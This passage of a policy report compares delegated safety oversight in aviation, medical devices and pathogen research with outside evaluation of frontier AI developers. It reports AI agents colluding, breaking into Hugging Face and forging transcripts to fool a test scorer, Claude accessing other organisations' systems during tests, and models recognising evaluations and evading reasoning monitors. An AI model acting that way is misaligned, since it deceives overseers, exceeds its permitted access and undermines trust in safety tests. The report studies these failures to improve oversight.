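The Transportation Department's inspector general audited the certification in 2021. *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* reports that the FAA and Boeing followed the established process, but the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The FAA's guidance also did not deal adequately with new technology in an existing model. An auditor who checked only compliance with procedure, as the monitor did with California's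 closed complaints, might have found little wrong.

Boeing also held back information. In a 2012 simulator test, one of its pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and considered the result catastrophic, according to the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Boeing's safety case assumed that pilots would react within about four seconds. Some employees with delegated authority knew about the test but did not tell the FAA. In a 2016 company survey, 39 per cent of respondents had perceived undue pressure in their delegated work.

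In a 2021 agreement with federal prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training about how MCAS worked. Another part of the FAA knew about the change to MCAS but did not tell that group, so deception was not the only reason the group was uninformed.

Democratic staff wrote the House report, which blamed Boeing's management and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. An investigation by the Senate Commerce Committee, then under a Republican chairman, was also critical. Its staff found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests of pilots' reactions to an MCAS failure. The FAA was running these tests after two crashes to decide whether the MAX could fly again, and they should have been independent of Boeing.

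#### The 2020 reforms

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can change a plane's flight path without a command from the crew. The FAA approves each employee a company picks for delegated work, and it has to check a manufacturer's assumptions about pilots' reactions before it delegates approval of a critical design feature. If these rules had applied in 2016, Boeing would have had to disclose the expanded MCAS, and the FAA would have had to examine the four-second assumption.

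The rules still depend on FAA engineers having time to read what they receive. The agency continued to struggle with limited engineering resources, according to Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021). The Department of Transportation's inspector general doubted that the FAA's supervision could identify future high-risk problems at Boeing's unit. It made 14 recommendations, and the FAA accepted them all.

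In February 2024, an expert panel required by the act found that Boeing had reorganised the unit in ways that made retaliation harder, but that managers could still punish its members through decisions about pay and furloughs. Later that year, the inspector general also found weaknesses in the FAA's supervision of Boeing's factories, which is separate from certifying designs (Office of Senator Tammy Duckworth, *Duckworth Reacts to New Federal Report Detailing FAA’s Boeing Oversight Failures*).

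The FAA still delegates certification work to Boeing. In 2025 it renewed Boeing's authority for three years. That September it let Boeing resume issuing some of the final certificates for individual MAX planes, a task the FAA had taken over in 2019. The FAA now has more say in choosing the people who do the delegated work, but Boeing still pays them.

### PIP and TÜV Rheinland

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants around the world until 2010. It did the first review itself by controlling the quality of its implants and recording what went into them. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body that PIP chose and paid, then audited PIP's quality system.

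The approved design used medical-grade silicone gel from the supplier Nusil. PIP filled many implants with industrial silicone and passed it off as the much more expensive medical gel, according to Reuters' *Top court rules against German certifier in French breast implant case* (2018). More than 400,000 women in 68 countries received PIP implants, according to FDAnews' *French Court Overturns Ruling in Implant Suit* (2015). French health inspectors uncovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures.

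TÜV visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance, which gave PIP time to prepare. In *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case*, TÜV Rheinland argues that PIP systematically hid all evidence of other materials, and that TÜV's legal role was to check PIP's procedures, not to test the finished implants.

An audit based on documents works badly against a company that is willing to falsify them, because the auditor may only be checking one false record against another. But some figures are harder to make agree. If a company sells 100,000 implants a year and each contains 300 grams of gel, it needs at least 30 tonnes. If it bought only ten tonnes of approved gel, most of the implants must contain something else. An auditor could make this comparison without a laboratory or a surprise visit, and could ask the supplier how much it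 had sold to guard against forged invoices.

#### What the courts decided

In 2013 a French commercial court found TÜV liable and ordered it to pay initial compensation. CMS's *French PIP/TÜV decision* analyses this ruling. An appeal court in Aix-en-Provence cleared TÜV in 2015, but France's highest court, the Court of Cassation, overturned that decision in October 2018 and ordered a new appeal, as Hielard and Taix (2018) reported.

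A month earlier, the Court of Cassation had finalised the criminal convictions of PIP's executives and recognised TÜV as a victim of their fraud, according to Informa Pharma Intelligence's *French Supreme Court Finalizes PIP Fraud Rulings And Executive Sentencings* (2018). These rulings are compatible because an auditor can be careless and also be deceived by fraud.

The Court of Justice of the European Union had clarified the legal test in 2017, in a case brought by a German patient. It ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records. But if there was evidence that a device might not comply, they had to take all necessary steps to meet their obligations. Taylor Wessing (2017) noted that this left national courts to decide liability under their own rules.

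German and French courts then reached different conclusions about TÜV. Germany's Federal Court of Justice dismissed the patient's claim because it saw nothing that should have alerted TÜV. According to Jones Day's *French Supreme Court* (2019), France's Court of Cassation reasoned that TÜV should have investigated further, because TÜV's side had stated that it checked PIP's raw-material records. TÜV might then have discovered that PIP's gel purchases from Nusil clearly did not match its implant sales.

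This reasoning gives auditors an incentive not to open the purchase records, because an auditor who opens them and misses the discrepancy has more to explain later than one who never looked. An explicit duty to compare purchases with sales would remove that incentive.

The Paris Court of Appeal reheard the case and ruled in May 2021, eight years after the first judgment. According to TÜV Rheinland's *Decision of the Paris Court of Appeal* (2021), it dismissed many of the claims, notably those over implants received before September 2006. It held TÜV liable to other claimants, so a woman's right to compensation could depend on the date of her operation.

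#### Surprise visits

Mezher (2017) observed in *EU Court of Justice Clarifies Product Liability for Notified Bodies* that the scandal strongly influenced the EU's new device rules. Notified bodies must now visit each manufacturer of higher-risk devices unannounced at least once every five years and test samples of its products.

PIP worked with TÜV for about 12 years, so under this rule it would have had at least two surprise visits. If each had a 60 per cent chance of exposing the industrial gel, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 84 per cent. But the first might not have come for five years, and women would have received the implants in the meantime. More frequent visits would shorten the wait, though notified bodies have had trouble keeping up with their existing work.

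### Research on enhanced pathogens

Some scientists alter viruses so that they spread more easily or cause worse disease, usually to learn which natural changes might start a pandemic. An accident with such a virus could be catastrophic. In 2017 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) therefore added a second review for proposals it was considering funding.

Staff at the funding agency did the first review. They had to refer a proposal to a panel if they "reasonably anticipated" that it would create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. The panel consisted of HHS officials, so it was outside the funding agency but inside the same department. It weighed the risks and benefits and gave advice that the agency did not have to follow.

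Funding agencies had referred three proposals by September 2022, after almost five years, according to GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023). All three concerned influenza and came from the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Two were older projects that the government had paused in 2014, and they resumed after the panel approved them. The panel found the third acceptable with extra precautions, but NIAID funded it only after the researchers switched to methods that did not involve enhanced pathogens. HHS listed just four referrals by July 2025, according to GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026).

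#### What the small number means

Three referrals may be too few, but the number alone does not prove it. When the government paused funding for certain virus experiments in 2014, NIH identified 21 affected projects. That suggests there was more work of this kind than three referrals would imply, although the pause used different criteria. Each year NIH also supported 200 to 300 proposals and projects involving agents on a separate list of dangerous pathogens and toxins, but most of that work may not have involved making the agents more dangerous.

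The review may also have had effects that the count does not show. Within NIAID, a programme officer identified possible cases, and a committee then decided whether to refer them. Applicants whose work needed the panel's review could instead remove the risky experiments or submit a new proposal. If many did so, the prospect of review made research safer without producing referrals.

GAO's main objection was that HHS had never defined "reasonably anticipated". One expert told GAO that the phrase could mean that an enhanced pathogen was more likely than not, while others might take it to mean that one was certain. Under either reading, an experiment with a 30 per cent chance of creating a pandemic virus would not require a referral, even though that risk would worry most people.

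NIAID had written its own guidance for applying the criteria, which GAO took as a sign that they were unclear, though NIH officials disagreed. The guidance advised staff to refer doubtful cases, which was sensible because the panel could see only what the agencies sent it. Nobody outside the agencies routinely checked a sample of the proposals they did not refer, so HHS could not tell whether three was the right number of referrals.

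GAO also could not judge the panel's expertise, because HHS kept its members' qualifications secret. Officials had a serious reason to protect the members' identities, since some staff had received threats. But HHS could have published the range of qualifications without naming anyone, as GAO recommended. By December 2025, HHS had not carried out GAO's 2023 recommendations on referral and transparency.

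#### A new policy, then another

In May 2024 the White House issued a broader policy, due to take effect a year later. It made researchers and their institutions responsible for identifying risky projects before the funding agency assessed them. In May 2025 a new administration ordered the policy replaced and funding suspended for "dangerous gain-of-function research", its term for the most worrying experiments. NIH suspended funding for such projects in June.

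The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came in July. It bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. A new independent body must review research that only might produce a dangerous result, and should normally give its recommendation within 90 days.

Researchers must now state in writing whether their proposal falls into either category, and their institution must confirm the statement. The funding agency then checks the statement for every proposal it is considering. A proposal can therefore reach the new body if either the researcher or the agency flags it, although researchers who want a grant have a reason to describe their work as harmless.

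The policy addresses some of GAO's criticisms. Under the policy, research has the "potential" for a dangerous outcome if relevant experts would expect that outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood", which covers the 30 per cent case. The review body must name its members, confirm that they have no conflicts of interest and report publicly each year. Its independence is less certain, because the funding agencies set it up and government officials can sit on it.

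The new body may also audit up to 25 per cent of the statements in which researchers report no such risk. The old system lacked this check on cleared cases. Auditing one statement in four could strongly deter false statements, which can lead to a five-year ban on federal funding. But the policy sets no minimum, so the body could audit very few statements or none.

Harsh penalties could also overload the reviewers. Failing to recognise and report dangerous research can itself lead to a five-year ban, so cautious researchers may flag anything doubtful. Clear definitions would limit such over-reporting, but even some supporters of tighter regulation fear that the policy's wording is too vague, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). The American Society for Microbiology objects that the policy could obstruct work on infectious diseases, as CIDRAP's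 *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports.

The policy gave agencies until mid-October 2026 to establish the review body and until mid-November to issue guidance to institutions. The suspension continues until the agencies have issued their guidance and the reviews are in place. A delay in setting up the review therefore keeps the research suspended, whereas Europe let older medical devices stay on sale when it ran short of reviewers.

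### The case for delegation

These failures do not show that regulators should do everything themselves. The FAA could not quickly hire 1,500 engineers who know Boeing's planes as well as Boeing's staff. If its few engineers had to approve every routine part, they would have less time for unfamiliar systems. The FAA was also delegating work between February 2009 and April 2018, when no passenger died in an accident on an American airline. Better training and maintenance deserve much of the credit, but that record would have been unlikely if the system had regularly approved dangerous designs.

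The inspector general accepted this logic and called for a "risk-based approach" to supervising delegated work, according to AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021). In Gujarat, officials who chose which factories to inspect also achieved more than random visits, but those officials had no stake in the result. The FAA depended on Boeing for much of what it knew about MCAS, which looked like a modest addition to a familiar plane. An agency that learns about risks mainly from the company may assign its best engineers to the wrong problems.

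Scarcity is also a weaker excuse in the other two cases. A panel that received three proposals in almost five years could surely have reviewed more, and TÜV would have needed only an afternoon to compare PIP's gel purchases with its sales.

The FAA could re-examine a random sample of the approvals it considers low-risk and still keep most of the benefit of delegation. If its 45 supervisors each worked 1,600 hours a year and spent a tenth of that time on these checks, they would have 7,200 hours, enough for 180 checks a year at 40 hours each. Boeing's staff would not know in advance which approvals would be checked.

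## How frontier AI developers combine internal testing with outside evaluation

A frontier AI developer writes most of the rules it applies to its models, whereas the FAA wrote the rules that Boeing's engineers applied to the 737 MAX. The developer decides which dangers to test a new model for and which results would be alarming. It also often chooses the outsiders who check its work, although some laws and codes now limit these choices.

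### Internal tests and the uses of outsiders

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier AI developers, described the usual procedure in August 2025. In the internal review, a company's own staff first test whether a model has crossed a *capability threshold*, such as the ability to give substantial help to someone building a biological weapon. If it has, the company adds safeguards, for example filters that block dangerous answers. Staff then assess how well the safeguards work and whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

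The capability test therefore acts as a filter. Suppose the threshold is 50 per cent on a test of laboratory planning. If a model scores 45 because staff gave it poor instructions, but would score 60 with better ones, nobody goes on to assess its safeguards.

Outsiders can help with either step, and the Forum lists three functions for them. One is *confirmation*, in which they check the company's own work, as in a reliance arrangement. They might rerun a test whose result was surprising or close to a threshold, or ask whether a hacking exercise measures the ability to attack real systems or only skill at puzzles. They might also trace the company's reasoning from test results to its claim that the model is safe. Such a review relies on documents, which describe how safeguards should work rather than how they hold up under attack.

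For *robustness*, outsiders test the model with their own methods, which is closer to a repeat arrangement. They may try to get around the safeguards as a criminal would. This can reveal a weakness that rerunning the company's tests would never find.

The Forum's other function, *supplementation*, means lending the company expertise or extra staff. A company might hire biologists to design a test that its own engineers could not. The biologists would be doing part of the first-stage screen, much as internal auditors do part of the external audit when they give direct assistance. Their work improves the screen, but someone else still needs to check it, and the company should not count it as an independent review.

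The Forum suggests that limited confirmation may be enough for models far from any threshold, while models near one may also need testing by different methods. This saves scarce evaluators for the riskiest models. But the company uses its own tests to judge how close a model is to a threshold, so if those tests underestimate the model's abilities, the outside check will be lighter too. The Forum acknowledges that few organisations can do this work and that evaluators' results are hard to compare because the field has no technical standards.

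### Internal audit

Testing a model reveals little about whether its developer follows its own safety rules. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) examine how developers could have internal auditors who report to the board check this. While a model evaluator might test whether a model can plan a cyberattack, an internal auditor would check who could use the model before it had safeguards, whether the company's logs recorded what those people did, and whether anyone had the authority to stop the release.

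Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that outside checks of AI developers covered company-wide governance. Developers had commissioned outsiders to test for particular dangers, such as deception or skill at hacking, and had obtained security certificates. Neither the tests nor the certificates would necessarily reveal that a safeguard was missing from part of the business.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* is about a failure of this kind. An evaluator who tested the filters on the public product could have found that they worked well. An auditor who compared records of all the company's traffic with records of the traffic the filters screened would have been more likely to notice the gap, just as TÜV could have compared PIP's purchases with its sales.

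Audits of models also go out of date quickly. According to figures cited by Gomez and colleagues, major models appear about every 110 days, so a yearly audit would cover one model in three. Lines of authority and access rules change more slowly. Internal auditors can see sensitive material without the company sending it outside, though they may find it hard to stay independent in a fast-moving company still run by its founders. A company could employ a chief auditor who brings in outside specialists.

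### Anthropic's rules for risk reports

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes how the company prepares the risk report it publishes every three to six months. Its specialists assess the risks and write a draft, and colleagues look for gaps in the evidence and reasoning. The chief executive and the official responsible for the policy then decide whether the assessment is adequate. They share the report with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees hold no shares in the company and help oversee it. At least 200 employees also receive the full text, so they can object if the public version leaves out something important.

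Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) also includes a review by Claude, the company's own model, of the chapter on misalignment. Claude may well catch errors, but its review is not independent, because the report is about Claude's own safety.

The policy requires an outside review of a report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version omits so much that readers could not meaningfully judge its conclusions. A model counts as highly capable once it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or once automated research seems to have doubled the pace of AI progress.

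Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one. In the policy's example, developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and make their algorithms three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. At double the pace, the yearly gain would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed this threshold. As a safeguard against a self-serving decision, the Trust can request an outside review at any time. It gained this power in April 2026, according to the policy's change log, and the policy also lets it approve the reviewers (Anthropic, 2026). The Next Web noted that the Trust had not yet requested a review, so the ones Anthropic has arranged so far seem to have been voluntary.

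Reviewers must know how tests of AI models can mislead and must have reasons to be candid. They should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their income and reputation. Neither the reviewing organisation nor its reviewers may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the reviewers may not have close personal relationships with Anthropic's staff.

An outside reviewer sees almost the whole report, since Anthropic may withhold only what it must to obey the law or protect its legal rights. The reviewer then comments on the evidence, the reasoning and the company's choice of redactions. Anthropic sends the report to the reviewer at about the same time as to the board, and asks for comments within 30 days. By then the chief executive has already approved the report, so the reviewer's comments can embarrass the company but can't delay its decision. Anthropic hopes to complete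 outside reviews earlier in future.

### A survey of 16 employees

Anthropic began publishing outside reviews with a practice run in October 2025. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the company's models posed a very low but not negligible risk of acting in ways that contributed to a catastrophe. The company released their report with two reviews, one by its own staff and one by METR. For the later report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) saw a draft of the internal review and received answers to more than two dozen questions. Reading the internal review lets an outsider check whether the company acted on its criticism.

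METR's most detailed criticism concerned the February 2026 risk report, which claimed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Most of Anthropic's tests of this ability had become too easy for the model, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

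METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found several faults in the survey. One was that the lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent. If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40 per cent, they would all have chosen "unlikely", and Anthropic could have truthfully reported that none of them believed the model met the threshold, even though a 40 per cent chance would hardly be reassuring.

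Five employees initially gave higher answers. Anthropic contacted them to clarify, and four then chose the lowest answer. The fifth never answered the question directly, but Anthropic counted that person as a "no". METR had no particular reason to think the company had pressed anyone hard, although it saw only summaries of the conversations. Still, a company that questions only the people who gave alarming answers will correct only the mistakes that overstate the danger. Employees could also see from the survey's title and introduction that its purpose was to help rule the danger in or out, which may have influenced them.

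METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, based on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated research in a dangerous field. It would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. An outside review can therefore support a company's conclusion while rejecting its argument.

METR began its review on 6 March and published it nine weeks later, on 8 May, compared with the 30 days in Anthropic's current policy. Neither the report nor the review covered Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that already existed by then.

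### More access and more redactions

METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report with very different levels of access. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only the company's internal version of the report, and they called their review relatively lightweight. For the section on automated research, METR also had extensive internal data.

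| METR's review | What METR could examine | Anthropic's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Automated research, May 2026 | The report, a confidential supplement and answers to questions | Could veto or redact, but did neither |
| Misalignment, October 2026 | The internal version of the report only | Could veto or redact, but did neither |
| Automated research, November 2026 | A private version of the report and extensive internal data | Could redact confidential information, and removed most of the key evidence |

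In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR analysed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its employees for about 11 weeks, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times and quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thought Anthropic had probably crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". In its August report, by contrast, Anthropic had judged that its research was not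 yet going twice as fast.

The range includes values above and below two, so the data are inconclusive. The threshold also requires it to be plausible that AI caused most of the acceleration, and METR did attribute most of it to AI. If Anthropic accepted Cotra's reading, its models would count as highly capable, and any heavily redacted report would require an outside review. Anthropic's own judgment therefore affects how much outside scrutiny it must accept.

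Readers cannot check METR's estimate very well. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, but let METR state its main conclusions freely and list the important types of evidence it could not discuss.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to speed up. This concern is reasonable because helping competitors accelerate would worsen the danger METR was studying. But the more confidential evidence a reviewer sees, the more the public has to trust the reviewer's judgment. A second evaluator with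 the same access could check METR's reasoning without more details becoming public.

### A joint assessment of four companies

OpenAI and Google have also let METR examine their internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta on the risk that AI agents working inside a company might deliberately cause harm there.

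METR built its own case instead of critiquing one a company had written. It asked what harm the agents could do, why they might attempt it, and whether the company's controls would leave them an opportunity. According to *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, backlist's repost of METR's summary, the evaluators tested internal models and could read their *chains of thought*, the written reasoning a model produces before it acts. Each company received a private report and could decide which of its confidential evidence METR published, but none had editorial control.

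This gave METR more freedom than it had in the May and October reviews of Anthropic's reports, which the company could have vetoed. Choosing its own questions also let METR look for problems that a company's report might leave out. But a review of a written risk report can test a company's specific claims one by one, and the company then has to defend or correct them. The pilot's assessment period ran only from 16 February to 16 March, so the pilot could not replace regular checks as new models came into use.

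### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI invited outsiders to study the agents' behaviour while its own investigation continued. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what the outsiders found.

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, did the work. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but returned twice and spent six days there in total. METR took no fee but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

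#### What the agents did

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which each had to break into a piece of software through a particular flaw. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the targets cannot be attacked this way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents that should have been working separately began sharing messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

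METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the automated scorer worked, not to steal answers. The agents believed the scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had succeeded, so they tried to falsify them. OpenAI's version of the test did not include this check. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained faked commands or results, all apparently small trials. METR could not rule out subtler forgeries, which would be hard to detect.

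#### What METR could see

On its first two visits, METR worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the break-in. METR pointed out that the set was incomplete, and OpenAI supplied more for the third visit, bringing the total to about 1,300. If the investigators had stopped after two days as planned, they would have depended on a selection made by the company they were investigating.

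To check for gaps, METR then picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. From this sample, it estimated that the agents in its transcripts had written well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages. The method resembles the lawyers' elusion test, and reviewers could use it whenever a company supplies the files.

The investigators also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. But they could not search the company's systems themselves, and they could not run new tests on the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated it.

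#### What the investigation left out

OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions, all about the agents and the test. The questions did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the planned fixes would prevent a repeat. OpenAI also set 13 July as the last day to be studied, although agents compromised some of its own systems after that. The report is therefore a good source on what the agents did to Hugging Face, but gives little help in judging OpenAI. METR could investigate only what OpenAI allowed, whereas the 737 MAX investigators could use legal powers to follow the evidence into Boeing's management.

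METR has called for fuller investigations that also cover causes in training and proposed remedies. The Decoder reported that these could take weeks or months, while a narrower investigation could establish basic facts sooner.

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments, so nobody could read them all in six days. METR gave much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Copies of the same model made up about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. METR found that its analysis agents made mistakes and tended to describe the attackers' conduct too charitably, and it could not rule out that the analysis agents lied. A model from another company would not have been judging copies of itself, though Hossain and colleagues' results suggest it might have made many of the same honest errors.

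An evaluator that refuses a fee still has a reason to be lenient if it depends on companies to invite it. METR needs good relations with AI companies, and a harsh report might discourage them from inviting outsiders after the next incident. METR was unusually frank about this, acknowledging that it affected some decisions during drafting and redaction, though it stood by its conclusions.

### Staff who talk to evaluators

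Outside evaluators also depend on employees who can explain the data and point out what is missing. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out.

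The three researchers dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said he had heard that the problem was how he communicated with METR, and argued that talking to METR was his job. In a joint letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly right. Talking to METR may have been Korbak's job, but he may still have broken a rule about what to share or how. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in such rules, because a leak could help competitors or hackers. Settling who is right would require seeing the rules and the messages.

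The dismissals may make outside review harder in either case. An employee who is unsure what the rules permit, and has just seen three colleagues lose their jobs, will probably tell an evaluator less. Giving staff and evaluators a written list of permitted topics would reduce that uncertainty. They could also talk in a channel that both organisations can read, as happened when METR reviewed Anthropic's February report. That would protect honest employees from later disputes, though some might be less candid if their managers could read every message.

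### An incident that an internal search missed

Preparing for an outside review can expose mistakes before the review begins. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search, which relied on AI agents, had missed some relevant transcripts. Staff found these in August while collecting material for METR, and identified a fourth incident among them.

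Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first stage searched for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million, about 2 per cent. In the second, Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

Checking that the scan finds the four known cases is useful, like testing a laboratory with slides known to be abnormal. But with so few cases, a scan that detected only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6 per cent of the time. Anthropic's staff also knew what these incidents looked like when they designed the scan, so it may be worse at finding unfamiliar ones.

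An outside evaluation partner also contributed to the incidents. It had built all the tests involved, and a configuration error connected them to the internet while Claude's instructions described a simulation. A company that relies on outside test designers also has to check their work.

### Models that recognise tests

In those incidents, Claude's instructions described a real environment as a test. Evaluators more often worry that a model will recognise a test and behave better than it otherwise would. In the limitations of its August report, Anthropic says that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

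*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) examined a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96 per cent of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. OpenAI's system card (safety report) for GPT-6.2 Astra also records more signs that the model recognised when it was being tested. In some tests, it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

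A simple formula shows how much this could distort results. Let m be the rate at which a model misbehaves when it does not suspect a test, and r the share of tests in which it suspects one and behaves well as a result. Evaluators will then see misbehaviour at a rate of:

(1 − r) × m

Suppose a model does something dangerous in 1 per cent of real tasks, and each evaluation team runs 500 tests. If the model never recognised a test, a team would have less than a 1 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong. If it recognised 96 per cent of the tests and behaved well in those, the observed rate would fall to 0.04 per cent, and a team would have about an 82 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong. Two teams, one inside the company and one outside, would have about a 67 per cent chance of both seeing nothing wrong. Their agreement would look reassuring, but it would mostly be due to the model recognising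 both sets of tests.

The British figure does not mean that the model's behaviour changed in 96 per cent of cases, because a model can suspect a test and still act as it would anyway. Some models may also have the same suspicion during ordinary work. The agents that attacked Hugging Face knew they were taking a test and broke the rules to pass it. A model's recognition of a test is therefore a reason to distrust good results, but it does not prove that the model is hiding something.

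Different tests help only if the model finds them harder to recognise as tests. Records of ordinary work are more promising, because a model that suspects a test only when the task looks artificial has less reason to be suspicious during real use. Anthropic could search hundreds of millions of its own transcripts, though these came largely from tests and training. An outside evaluator would need similar access to records of real use, with protection for customers' private data. It could then compare how often a model misbehaves in real use and in tests.

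## What laws, codes and bills require of outside AI evaluation

Most outside reviews of AI companies so far have been voluntary. Several governments now want to require them, or at least to decide who may offer them. Their rules differ on what the developer must produce first, what the outside reviewer does with it, who chooses and pays the reviewer, who counts as qualified, and what happens if no qualified reviewer is available.

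### Compliance audits and risk evaluations

A *compliance audit* checks whether a company did what the law and its own published policy require, while a *risk evaluation* judges how dangerous the company's models are. A company can do well in one and badly in the other.

Suppose a developer's policy says that staff will test every model for its ability to help with biological weapons and will hold back any model that scores above 60. A new model scores 55, and the company releases it. A compliance auditor would check that the test took place, that the records show the true score and that the right official approved the release. The company could pass this audit even if the test was poor or a model scoring 55 could already help a terrorist. A risk evaluator would look for these faults. The 737 MAX also proved unsafe even though the FAA and Boeing followed the established process when they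 certified it.

Compliance is usually easier to establish than risk, so a regulator can more easily punish a failure to comply. An accounting firm with a few AI specialists could probably do much of the checking, freeing up the scarcer risk evaluators. But the company writes much of the policy it has to follow. A promise of "appropriate testing" is almost impossible to break, and a company that faces penalties only for broken promises will promise less. Lawmakers can limit this problem by specifying what the policy must contain.

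The European Union's code of practice calls for outsiders to evaluate risk, but lets developers check their own compliance with their safety policies. Illinois requires a yearly outside audit of compliance, but not an outside evaluation of risk. An amendment in the Massachusetts Senate would require both, while Anthropic's proposed framework concentrates on risk. California does not require outside risk evaluations or compliance audits, but is preparing to certify people who could do either.

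| | EU code | California's two laws | Massachusetts amendment | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer produces first | Its own tests and a report to the regulator | Nothing new | A public risk report every 180 days | A public risk report every six months |
| What the outsider does | Tests the model | Whatever the client asks for | Audits compliance yearly and evaluates risk at least every 120 days | Evaluates risk and reviews the report |
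| Who chooses and pays | The developer chooses; the code does not say who pays | The client, since audits are optional | The developer chooses, and may pay if there is no other funding | The developer at first, perhaps with pooled funding and random assignment later |
| Who is qualified | Independent experts with secure systems | A state agency will set criteria | Independent and competent; the attorney general will set standards | Independent; the government would set standards |
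| If nobody qualified is free | The developer may go ahead, allowing for extra uncertainty | No effect | No exemption | No exemption, but a government agency might do the work |

### The European code

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the EU's AI Act requires companies with the most advanced models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks but is vague about how. The July 2025 Code of Practice offers one way to comply. Signing is voluntary, but companies that do not sign must show by other means that they meet the Act. The European Commission's power to demand information or recall models was due to start on 2 August 2026, or a year later for models released before August 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

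A developer that signs the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) has to assess at least four risks before it puts a model on the market: loss of human control, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Appendix 3.5 requires independent external evaluators to test the model in addition to the developer's own staff, unless one of two exemptions applies.

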